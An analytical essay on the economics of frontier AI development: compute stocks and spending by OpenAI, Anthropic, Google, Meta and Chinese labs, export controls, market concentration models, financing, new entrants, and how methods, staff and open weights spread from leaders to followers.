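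OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*. It spent $5 billion in 2024, so spending would grow about 2.2 times a year. The cost of final training runs could grow 3.5 times a year over the same period only if those runs took up a much larger share of the research budget.

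### Who has the compute

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company will spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. But spending is hard to compare across developers because Google and Meta own most of their chips and don't publish what their AI labs use. Chip counts allow a better comparison. These are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

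| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceX | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have been first. The estimates for Google and Meta are uncertain mainly because it is unclear how they divide their chips between their AI labs, other products and, at Google, cloud customers. SpaceX's range is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. SpaceX has since agreed to rent all of one of these data centres, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, so some of the compute in SpaceX's row now belongs in Anthropic's.

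OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power it has, but not how many chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the chips from the power by assuming that OpenAI's new chips match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. Suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s and older A100s, which need 1,500 and 1,000 watts each, including their share of the server's power. OpenAI would then have added 40,000 of each, with the H100s using 60 megawatts and the A100s 40. By this method, OpenAI's stock of chips grew about 17-fold in two years, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once, and so can afford to use a run of that size, once the most expensive in the world, as an experiment.

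Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two smaller developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Scaling the two companies' part-year figures up to a full year puts Anthropic's spending at about 18 times Zhipu's and 28 times MiniMax's. For research compute alone, the ratios are about 11 and 22.

### Export controls

American export controls account for part of this gap, because they limit which chips Chinese developers can buy and hold back Chinese chipmakers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, its output could be around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.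 Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Epoch AI estimates that, despite export controls, smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country. Trade records suggest that some came through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. If the central estimate is right, China's total stock was about 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

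Washington has also loosened the rules at times. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* describes the Trump administration's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for a 25 percent cut.

A shortage of chips cannot fully explain the compute gap between the US and China, because some Chinese developers were also short of money. If MiniMax had put all its 2025 spending into compute, it would have had about $420 million, and Anthropic would still have spent 16 times as much. Moonshot raised billions in 2026, so the supply of chips is more likely to be its limit. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, it depends on Chinese chip production, smuggling, and what Washington allows.

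### The cost of arriving second

A developer can match a leader's earlier model for less than the leader paid. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to identify what is in a photograph, with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

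The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls as chips improve and training methods need less compute. In the period that Pilz and colleagues studied, the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, a 1.4-fold gain each year. Better methods halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain each year. Together, these gains cut this cost by a factor of about 3.6 each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $28 million in a year and $8 million in two.

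The follower may also save on experiments, since the leader has already found out what works. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but its share drops to about 12 percent if the final runs of its video models are excluded, and Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. So there is little sign yet that followers can skip most of the experiments.

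This is also why the price of a follower's final run can understate the cost of developing its model. According to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, the final run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $4 million to $8 million. That is a reasonable estimate for repeating the run with the finished recipe, but it leaves out whatever DeepSeek spent on developing the recipe.

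### Why cheaper training need not close the gap

It is tempting to conclude that falling costs will erode the leader's advantage. Pilz and colleagues explain why that doesn't follow. They write a model's performance as

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big),$$

where $i$ is the money invested in training compute, $f_h$ converts money into operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Better chips raise $f_h$ and better methods raise $f_a$. Either improvement has two effects. Any given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it, which they call the access effect. And any given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The richest developer benefits from the second one too.

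Their example has three developers. Suppose they have budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million, and a new capability costs $10 billion at first, with the price falling tenfold in each period. The richest developer can afford it after one period, the next after two, and the smallest after three. By then, the richest can train a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start, and it still has a hundred times the effective compute of the smallest.

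Access to frontier capabilities spreads quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that it takes less than a year for them to reach models small enough to run on a personal computer.

The same reasoning gives a rough prediction for the time lag. If effective compute grows $G$-fold a year for everyone and a follower has $k$ times less than the leader, the follower's lag in years is

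$$L = \frac{\ln k}{\ln G}.$$

With budgets growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and efficiency by 3.6, $G$ is about 12.5. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget then lags by 11 months, and the lag stays constant as long as that ratio holds. If the leader's spending advantage doubles to twentyfold, the lag grows only to 14 months.

Open models are about six months behind, which at this pace corresponds to a gap in effective compute of about 3.5 to one. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute to be only six months behind, something else must supply a factor of nearly three. Copied ideas or training on the leaders' outputs could account for it. Or the efficiency figure, which comes from image recognition, may be too low for language models. The developers of the best open models may also have more compute than MiniMax and Zhipu, whose accounts are public.

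Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay fixed and that all developers get the same efficiency improvements. When they drop these assumptions, the leader's advantage tends to grow. Large developers had been raising their spending faster than others and had started to keep their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Some leaders also design their own chips, which they can use earlier and more cheaply than outsiders.

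Diminishing returns could narrow the gap between developers. According to research summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026), "meek" models, trained with modest resources, will approach the performance of the best ones because each extra dollar of compute buys less improvement than the last. Suppose that ten times the compute always cuts a model's error rate by a fifth, and that the leader always has ten times the follower's compute. When the follower gets 50 percent of questions wrong, the leader gets 40 percent wrong. By the time the follower's error rate has fallen to 5 percent, the leader's is 4 percent, so the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to one.

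The value of one more point of accuracy depends on the task. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that fails 5 percent of steps finishes the job about 8 percent of the time, while one that fails 4 percent finishes it 13 percent of the time. Pilz and colleagues add that in direct contests, such as trading or a court case, a slight edge can bring most of the reward. The convergence argument works best for tasks with a ceiling, like reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and had almost nothing left to gain. Similarly, GLM-5.2 nearly matches GPT-5.5 on school mathematics but scores far lower at rewriting software.

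## Whether rising costs leave only a few developers

If each generation of models costs several times as much as the last, fewer developers may be able to afford the next one. The argument has four premises:

1. Developing a frontier model is a large fixed cost, which is the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion.
2. Serving one more user is cheap.
3. Customers pay more for the best model, so a developer can't escape the cost by settling for a weaker one.
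4. The market's revenue is too small for many developers to recover the cost.

When the fixed cost is high and serving each user is cheap, the developer with the most users has the lowest cost per user, an effect economists call economies of scale. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concludes that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Two developers that train similar models each pay the full cost of training for nearly the same product. The same model can also plan a holiday and check code, so a developer that specialises in one use gains little.

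The two economists expected intense competition behind the frontier, where training costs less and more engineers know how to do it. They didn't think even GPT-4's reported cost of over $100 million would keep rivals out for long, but expected larger models to create the real barrier. In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they described fierce competition among the leaders but still thought economies of scale could concentrate the market.

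### How many developers a market can support

Suppose that developers share the market equally. If customers spend $R$ a year in total, a fraction $m$ is left after the cost of serving them, and each developer must spend $F$ a year to stay at the frontier, then the number that can break even is

$$N = \frac{mR}{F}.$$

If revenue is $100 billion, 80 percent of it is left after serving costs, and each developer has a fixed cost of $10 billion, the market supports eight developers. The table shows what happens if the fixed cost triples every year while revenue either doubles or quadruples.

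| Year | Fixed cost per developer | Revenue, if it doubles | Developers | Revenue, if it quadruples | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $100 billion | 8 | $100 billion | 8 |
| 1 | $30 billion | $200 billion | 5 | $400 billion | 10 |
| 2 | $90 billion | $400 billion | 3 | $1,600 billion | 14 |

Rising costs reduce the number of developers only if they outgrow revenue, and so far costs mostly haven't. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The two companies' spending on compute has grown three- to fourfold a year.

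But developers don't share revenue equally. You and Bye note that every other company devoted mainly to building models was earning less than $1 billion a year when last measured, in late 2025 or 2026. If the leader in the example takes half the revenue and each developer after it takes half as much as the one ahead, they have $40 billion, $20 billion, $10 billion, $5 billion and so on after serving costs. Only the first three can pay the $10 billion, although the market is as large as before.

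### When developers choose their own fixed costs

The example treats the fixed cost as given, but developers decide how much to spend. The economist John Sutton studied this difference in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In some industries, technology sets the fixed cost, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, so a growing market has room for more firms. In others, firms can spend more on research or advertising to make customers value their product more. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is endogenous because firms choose the amount, and sunk because they can't get the money back if they leave the market.

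A bigger market then makes quality more profitable, so firms spend more on it. If a hundred small firms shared a huge market, one of them could spend ten times as much as the rest, win a large share of the customers and increase its profit. Its rivals would have to match its spending or leave. The market can therefore keep growing without ever supporting many firms.

In one of Sutton's models, a firm that wants 1 percent more quality must raise its fixed spending by $\beta$ percent. The number of identical firms that break even is the solution of

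$$N + \frac{1}{N} - 2 = \frac{\beta}{2}.$$

The size of the market doesn't appear in the equation. Quality here means what customers will pay, so a product with twice the quality sells for twice the price. If doubling quality takes ten times the spending, $\beta$ is about 3.3 and there is room for about three firms. If it takes a hundred times the spending, $\beta$ is about 6.6 and there is room for five. Diminishing returns to compute leave room for more developers because outspending a rival brings a smaller advantage in quality.

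Sutton's theory fits AI only in part. It assumes that customers broadly agree on which product is better, but some want the best model for programming and others want a cheap assistant that runs on their own machines. It also assumes that quality comes from fixed spending, but some recent gains have come from extra computation each time a model answers. Developers pay for that computation per use, so small ones can offer it too. Still, Anthropic's spending has roughly followed the theory's prediction that a larger market brings more spending on quality. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, its revenue rose 14-fold and its research and development costs rose about fivefold, according to Tom's Hardware.

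### What Anthropic's accounts show

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Marketing and partner fees reduced this to 66 cents. Anthropic also spent at least 36 cents per dollar of revenue on compute for training, research and internal use of its models. A developer with the same compute bill for these purposes and a tenth of the revenue would have spent at least $3.64 per dollar of revenue.

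Serving a model costs much less than customers pay, but it isn't nearly free, as copying software is. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that ten times as much use costs the provider about ten times as much. This limits the advantage of size. At Anthropic's scale in early 2026, serving and research compute together cost about 51 cents per dollar of revenue. If spending on research compute stayed the same, doubling revenue would cut that to 33 cents, but even a tenfold increase would cut it only to 19 cents.

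Another difficulty is that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). Anthropic bought too little and had to rent more at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $17.0 billion but made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which costs far more than compute under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic can therefore roughly pay for its research out of sales, at least at current spending levels.

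Its net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but this is a poor guide to whether the business can support itself. Most of the loss was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can exchange for shares rose in value as the company did.

Over the year to the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold and its compute costs less than fivefold, based on figures in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). But revenue fell from 2.08 times the cost of compute in the second quarter to 1.72 times in the third, according to the research firm Sacra. If the ratio kept falling, the market would start to follow the shrinking column of the table, but one quarter of hurried buying is not enough to establish a trend.

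Slower growth could also hurt a leader with fixed commitments more than a follower that had ordered less. About half of Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments fall due before the end of 2030. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts alone will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver in full, compared with third-quarter revenue running at $68 billion a year.

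### Whether customers pay for the best

Revenue is the best evidence that rising costs leave only a few developers. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, even though the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. Part of that difference may come from brand, sales staff and restrictions on Chinese suppliers, rather than from customers paying more for better models.

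Many customers refuse to pay for the best models. Willison (2026) cites billing data from 70,000 companies that use the payment firm Ramp. In July, Claude Fable 5 accounted for 8 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 28 percent for the weaker but cheaper Opus 4.8. According to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, OpenAI cut the prices of two new models after corporate customers moved tasks to cheaper Chinese models. In *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one person told Axios that some open models were as good "without the price tag".

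This leaves room for developers behind the frontier, but it doesn't necessarily help them pay to reach it. If customers choose a Chinese model because it is cheap, its developer can't raise the price much to fund a bigger training run. Leaders can also compete on price. Anthropic said that tasks cost about 40 percent less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, and that the change didn't reduce the company's margins. The premise holds best for difficult work, where a weaker model fails often enough to cost more than it saves.

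### How revenue turns into compute

Better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute helps to make better models. Whether this loop widens a gap depends on how strongly revenue responds. Suppose two developers spend the same fraction of their revenue on compute, and their revenues follow

$$\frac{R_1}{R_2} = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^a,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are their stocks of compute. If $a$ is 1.5, a twofold lead in compute becomes 2.8-fold in the next round and 4.8-fold in the one after. If $a$ is 0.5, the lead shrinks to 1.4 and then 1.2. The loop exists in both cases, but the leader pulls away only when extra compute brings a more than proportional increase in revenue.

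OpenAI's early lead didn't grow in this way. OpenAI spent about two and a half times as much as Anthropic on cloud compute in 2025, yet Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the change comes from accounting, because when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share. But this difference can't explain how fast Anthropic caught up, and Anthropic's success with coding models evidently mattered more than the size of its budget.

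The loop could still separate these two companies from everyone else. If their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, their share would grow by a third each year. Josh You of Epoch AI calculates that their share would rise from 20 percent to about 80 percent within five years.

The calculation can't hold for long, because no share can exceed 100 percent. The pair couldn't reach 80 percent of the world's AI compute without renting a good deal of it from Google and Meta, which own about a third. As the pair's share grew, their expansion would depend increasingly on how fast the whole industry could build. Epoch AI estimates that continued fourfold growth would then require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. In June 2026, the largest cloud companies' investment was already on course to exceed,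 by the third quarter, the money their businesses brought in.

Until the leaders hit that limit, their buying makes compute scarcer for others. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent by May 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

### Who can borrow and who can rent

A leading developer can expand before it has the revenue to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans financing data centres and chips for Anthropic. The company had announced the plan in November 2025, when it was earning less than $9 billion a year.

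In the largest loan, a separate company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys chips designed by Google, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by having the chips sold, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75 percent interest, while the last $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee, pays 8.5 percent. The difference in rates overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because holders of the unguaranteed debt are also repaid only after the others.

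Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the frontier, while The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck for the industry as a whole. Both could be right. Anthropic was growing faster than almost any company of its size ever had, and its suppliers were willing to guarantee its debts. A follower without such guarantees would pay more to borrow or might not find a lender, so easy credit for a leader is some evidence that the gaps between developers will widen.

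Shareholders have been just as willing. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing in November 2026 and another $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All six sell chips or cloud services. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude, and compete with it. Such a company can profit from the leader's success even if its own models fall behind.

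Compute can also pass from a trailing developer to a leader. Musk's xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre for its Grok models, but SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents all of it and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. The rent rises to about $3.1 billion a month under the contract described in Anthropic's filing. After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

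This weakens the argument from sunk costs in one way. A developer whose model disappoints can recover much of what it spent on chips, so trying to reach the frontier is less risky. Only the money spent on experiments and training runs is lost. But the same rental market let Anthropic expand without waiting to build a data centre, using chips from a rival's supply. SpaceX is still competing, as it continues to train Grok and expand Colossus 2.

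### New entrants

Several new developers have appeared, which suggests that rising costs are not already closing the market. The most successful have had another business to fund them. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, made frontier AI a priority in late 2025, and within months its Muse Spark was close to the best models. Amazon can fund Ergo from its retail and cloud businesses. Neither company has to recover the cost of its models from users, so the break-even calculation doesn't limit how many such firms can stay in the market.

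Developers without that support are finding it harder to keep up. Mistral still releases large models, including Mistral Large 4, but it isn't among the leaders. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026) forecasts when six newly funded laboratories will first have a frontier model, defined roughly as one of the five best.

| Laboratory | Money raised | Forecast compute, end of 2028 | Median date for a frontier model |
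|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | 0.29 gigawatts | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion | 0.12 gigawatts | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines | Over $2 billion | 0.9 gigawatts | January 2032 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 0.16 gigawatts | October 2036 |
| Discovery Loop | First round still open | 0.21 gigawatts | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | 0.028 gigawatts | June 2039 |

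OpenAI, by comparison, expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. The first results from the new laboratories are modest. Thinking Machines' Inkling ranked thirteenth on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30 in October, when the fifth-place score was 54.

The dates are very uncertain, with a range of November 2027 to July 2039 for Safe Superintelligence. The forecaster also expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence first, and someone who doubts that would probably give the newcomers better odds. Because only five models can be in the top five, a sixth developer could equal today's leaders and still not count.

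Chip suppliers have a reason to keep such companies in business, since Nvidia would have little power to set prices in a market with only two big buyers. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence in July, and Reflection rents chips on SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus for $150 million a month. Money and chips are therefore available for a serious attempt, but so far the market fits Vipra and Korinek's prediction of a few leaders with many others behind them fairly well. The tendency they describe towards a single producer hasn't appeared.

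### The comparison with chip making

Chip making is the usual example of rising costs driving companies out. More than twenty companies made chips with the most advanced processes in the early 2000s. By 2018, when GlobalFoundries gave up developing its next process, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were left. A leading factory cost a few billion dollars in 2000 and roughly $20 billion by 2020, while the world's chip sales only about doubled. Costs therefore grew faster than revenue, as in the first half of the table.

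The most important difference between AI and chipmaking is that AI revenue has grown much faster than chip sales did. AI developers can also rent what they need by the month, whereas nobody could rent a leading-edge factory and run their own process in it. Knowledge also spreads more easily in AI. A follower can learn from a leader's published papers, its former staff and its model's answers, while buying a TSMC chip reveals little about how to make one.

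GlobalFoundries could stop at an older generation of chip technology and keep selling chips for cars and radios, which customers still need years later. An AI model loses its value sooner, because within a year or so a rival may offer the same ability for a fraction of the price or for free. A developer that stops spending on research may therefore not have a secure older business to fall back on.

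## How ideas, staff and open models reach followers

A developer that spends billions on research cannot keep everything it learns to itself. Rivals read its papers, hire its staff and, if it releases the weights, download its models. Even when the developer doesn't explain how it built a new model, rivals can see from the model what is possible.

Such spillovers clearly help followers, but knowledge also flows to leaders. Epoch AI says a force narrows a gap only if it helps followers more than leaders, so this condition has to hold for each channel separately.

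### What copying can achieve

The gap in effective compute between a leader and a follower is

$$\frac{C_L}{C_F} \times \frac{E_L}{E_F},$$

where $C$ is compute and $E$ is the efficiency of a developer's methods and data. Copying changes only the second ratio. If the leader has ten times the compute and its methods are twice as efficient, the gap is twenty to one. A follower that copies every method cuts it to ten to one, which at the pace of progress assumed earlier for training costs would shorten its lag from 14 months to 11. To get any closer with the same compute, it would need methods that the leader lacks.

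Copying could also spare the follower some experiments. If a leader uses a tenth of its research compute for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, a follower that needed no experiments could match those runs with a tenth of the leader's research compute. But Zhipu used about 12 percent of its research compute for final runs, and at that share a tenfold gap in research compute would shrink only to about an eightfold gap in compute for final runs.

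Published papers are the broadest channel. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced the origins of 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 methods he found in its model, and that share may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. But leaders read the same papers, so a public method doesn't by itself favour followers.

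A follower also needs time to train its own model, even if it understands a new model's methods on the day of release. Epoch AI assumes that this training takes three months, during which the leader keeps improving its own models.

### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its training. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek gave scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 was ahead on six. But DeepSeek chose those benchmarks, and in Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, open models took 8.5 months to catch up.

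Epoch AI's breakdown of R1's training starts with DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built it. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, a short piece of text, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining took

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. In the main round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote roughly 2 trillion tokens of trial answers, which added about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That figure could be twice too high, because it borrows the number of answers per step from DeepSeek's earlier work.

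The total is about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and Epoch AI estimates ten times that for o1. That estimate is speculative because Epoch assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards.

Even if the ratio is right, copying explains only part of it. DeepSeek released V3 seven months after GPT-4o, and methods had improved in the meantime. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, seven months of progress would account for a factor of nearly four. The rest would have to come from DeepSeek's own ideas and possibly from training on OpenAI's outputs.

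DeepSeek had already developed most of R1's ingredients during 2024, including its method of reinforcement learning. From o1, it most plausibly gained confidence that this kind of training would work, and richer rivals gained the same confidence. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. DeepSeek then published its training method, while most frontier developers disclosed relatively little about theirs, so the leaders got the most detailed public account of reasoning training from a follower.

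### The AlphaFold reproductions

Knowing that something is possible has helped followers most in biology. At a conference in late 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, but described the system only in outline. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five features that the team knew from the presentation, such as that the network adjusted the positions of atoms directly. The team didn't have the exact design or the training methods, but they tried many designs and by May 2021 had a working system, RoseTTAFold. Their paper came out on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's.

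RoseTTAFold scored about 80 out of 100 for matching the true shapes of the conference's test proteins, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about half as many as AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues thought that limited hardware might partly explain its lower score, since their chips didn't have enough memory to train on large proteins whole.

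Later cases suggest that secrecy made little difference. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 and described its method in a journal. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*, a small university team matched its accuracy about seven months later, in December, after four months of work. In February 2026 DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, announced a stronger system, IsoDDE, without explaining how it worked. "We know nothing of the details," a biologist building open alternatives said in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Yet by July, about five months after the announcement, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) had introduced an open model reported to be as accurate as IsoDDE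 at predicting how molecules fit together.

These cases probably make a frontier language model look easier for a follower to reproduce than it is. Biologists share most known protein structures in a public database, and AlphaFold 2 took less than a thousandth of R1's compute. A developer that has to buy its data and wait for chips can't act on the same hint as quickly.

### Staff and open weights

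Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. Some move from leading developers to followers, such as from OpenAI to Mistral, while others leave universities for the richest companies. Higher pay helps the leaders attract staff. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a twofold difference even after adjusting for lower prices in China.

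Researchers also share knowledge without changing jobs. Lambert says it is accepted in Silicon Valley that they discuss their employers' technical secrets with friends after work. This helps nearby companies most, so it could keep OpenAI, Anthropic and Google close in capability while developers elsewhere fall further behind. Chinese developers share knowledge more publicly, by building on one another's models and papers.

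Open weights come closest to meeting Epoch AI's condition. A small developer can start from a finished model and skip pretraining, while a leader with a better model has little use for the weights. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) cites an investor's estimate that 80 percent of American start-ups use Chinese base models in their products. But the weights bring a follower only as far as the best open model, so they narrow the gaps among followers more than the gap with the frontier.

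### Why some innovations favour the rich

Some methods save a larger proportion of compute for developers who have more of it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, describe a new method by its compute-equivalent gain $f(C)$. If the old method uses compute $C$, the new one reaches the same performance with $C/f(C)$. When $f$ is constant, every developer saves the same proportion.

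But suppose that a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to $C^{-a}$ with the old method and $C^{-b}$ with the new one. Then

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-a/b},$$

which grows with compute whenever $b$ is larger than $a$. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. If an older design had an exponent of 0.062, ten times the compute would cut its avoidable error by 13 percent, compared with 19 percent for a Transformer. Both a leader and a follower can adopt the Transformer without paying for it, yet the difference between their models grows. Their time lag need not change, because the follower still reaches the leader's current compute after the same wait.

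To find out which innovations behave like this, the team first removed individual improvements from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed without them. Most of the improvements had reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. But a Transformer without most of the later improvements got better with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one.

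Extending these trends to 2023 levels of compute gave a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to Transformers accounted for 352-fold, and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data accounted for another 3.7-fold. Together, these changes account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Small developers therefore gained much less from the same published ideas than large ones did.

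The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Small models are also unusually sensitive to their training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no visible trend when they tried 16 combinations of settings at each model size, and found an accurate trend only when they tried 256. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for good settings might have improved the LSTM's results.

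Better public data may help followers more than leaders. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text, and that much of the work on recipes was needed to make very large runs possible. If they are right, public model designs, unlike public datasets, help leaders more than followers, though they didn't test this at large scale.

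### What it takes to test an idea

Leaders can also find out more easily which ideas work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small models but not in large ones. Others may look useless until a model is big enough. Training GPT-2 to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time.

Yet good ideas often start on modest hardware. The Transformer's inventors used eight chips of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2016. Barnett found that about half of his 36 methods would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. The requirement is rising, and if the trend continues, a typical new method will need around 1,000 H100s in 2028. Many followers could still afford that. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's annual spending on research compute would rent about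 8,000 H100s for a year.

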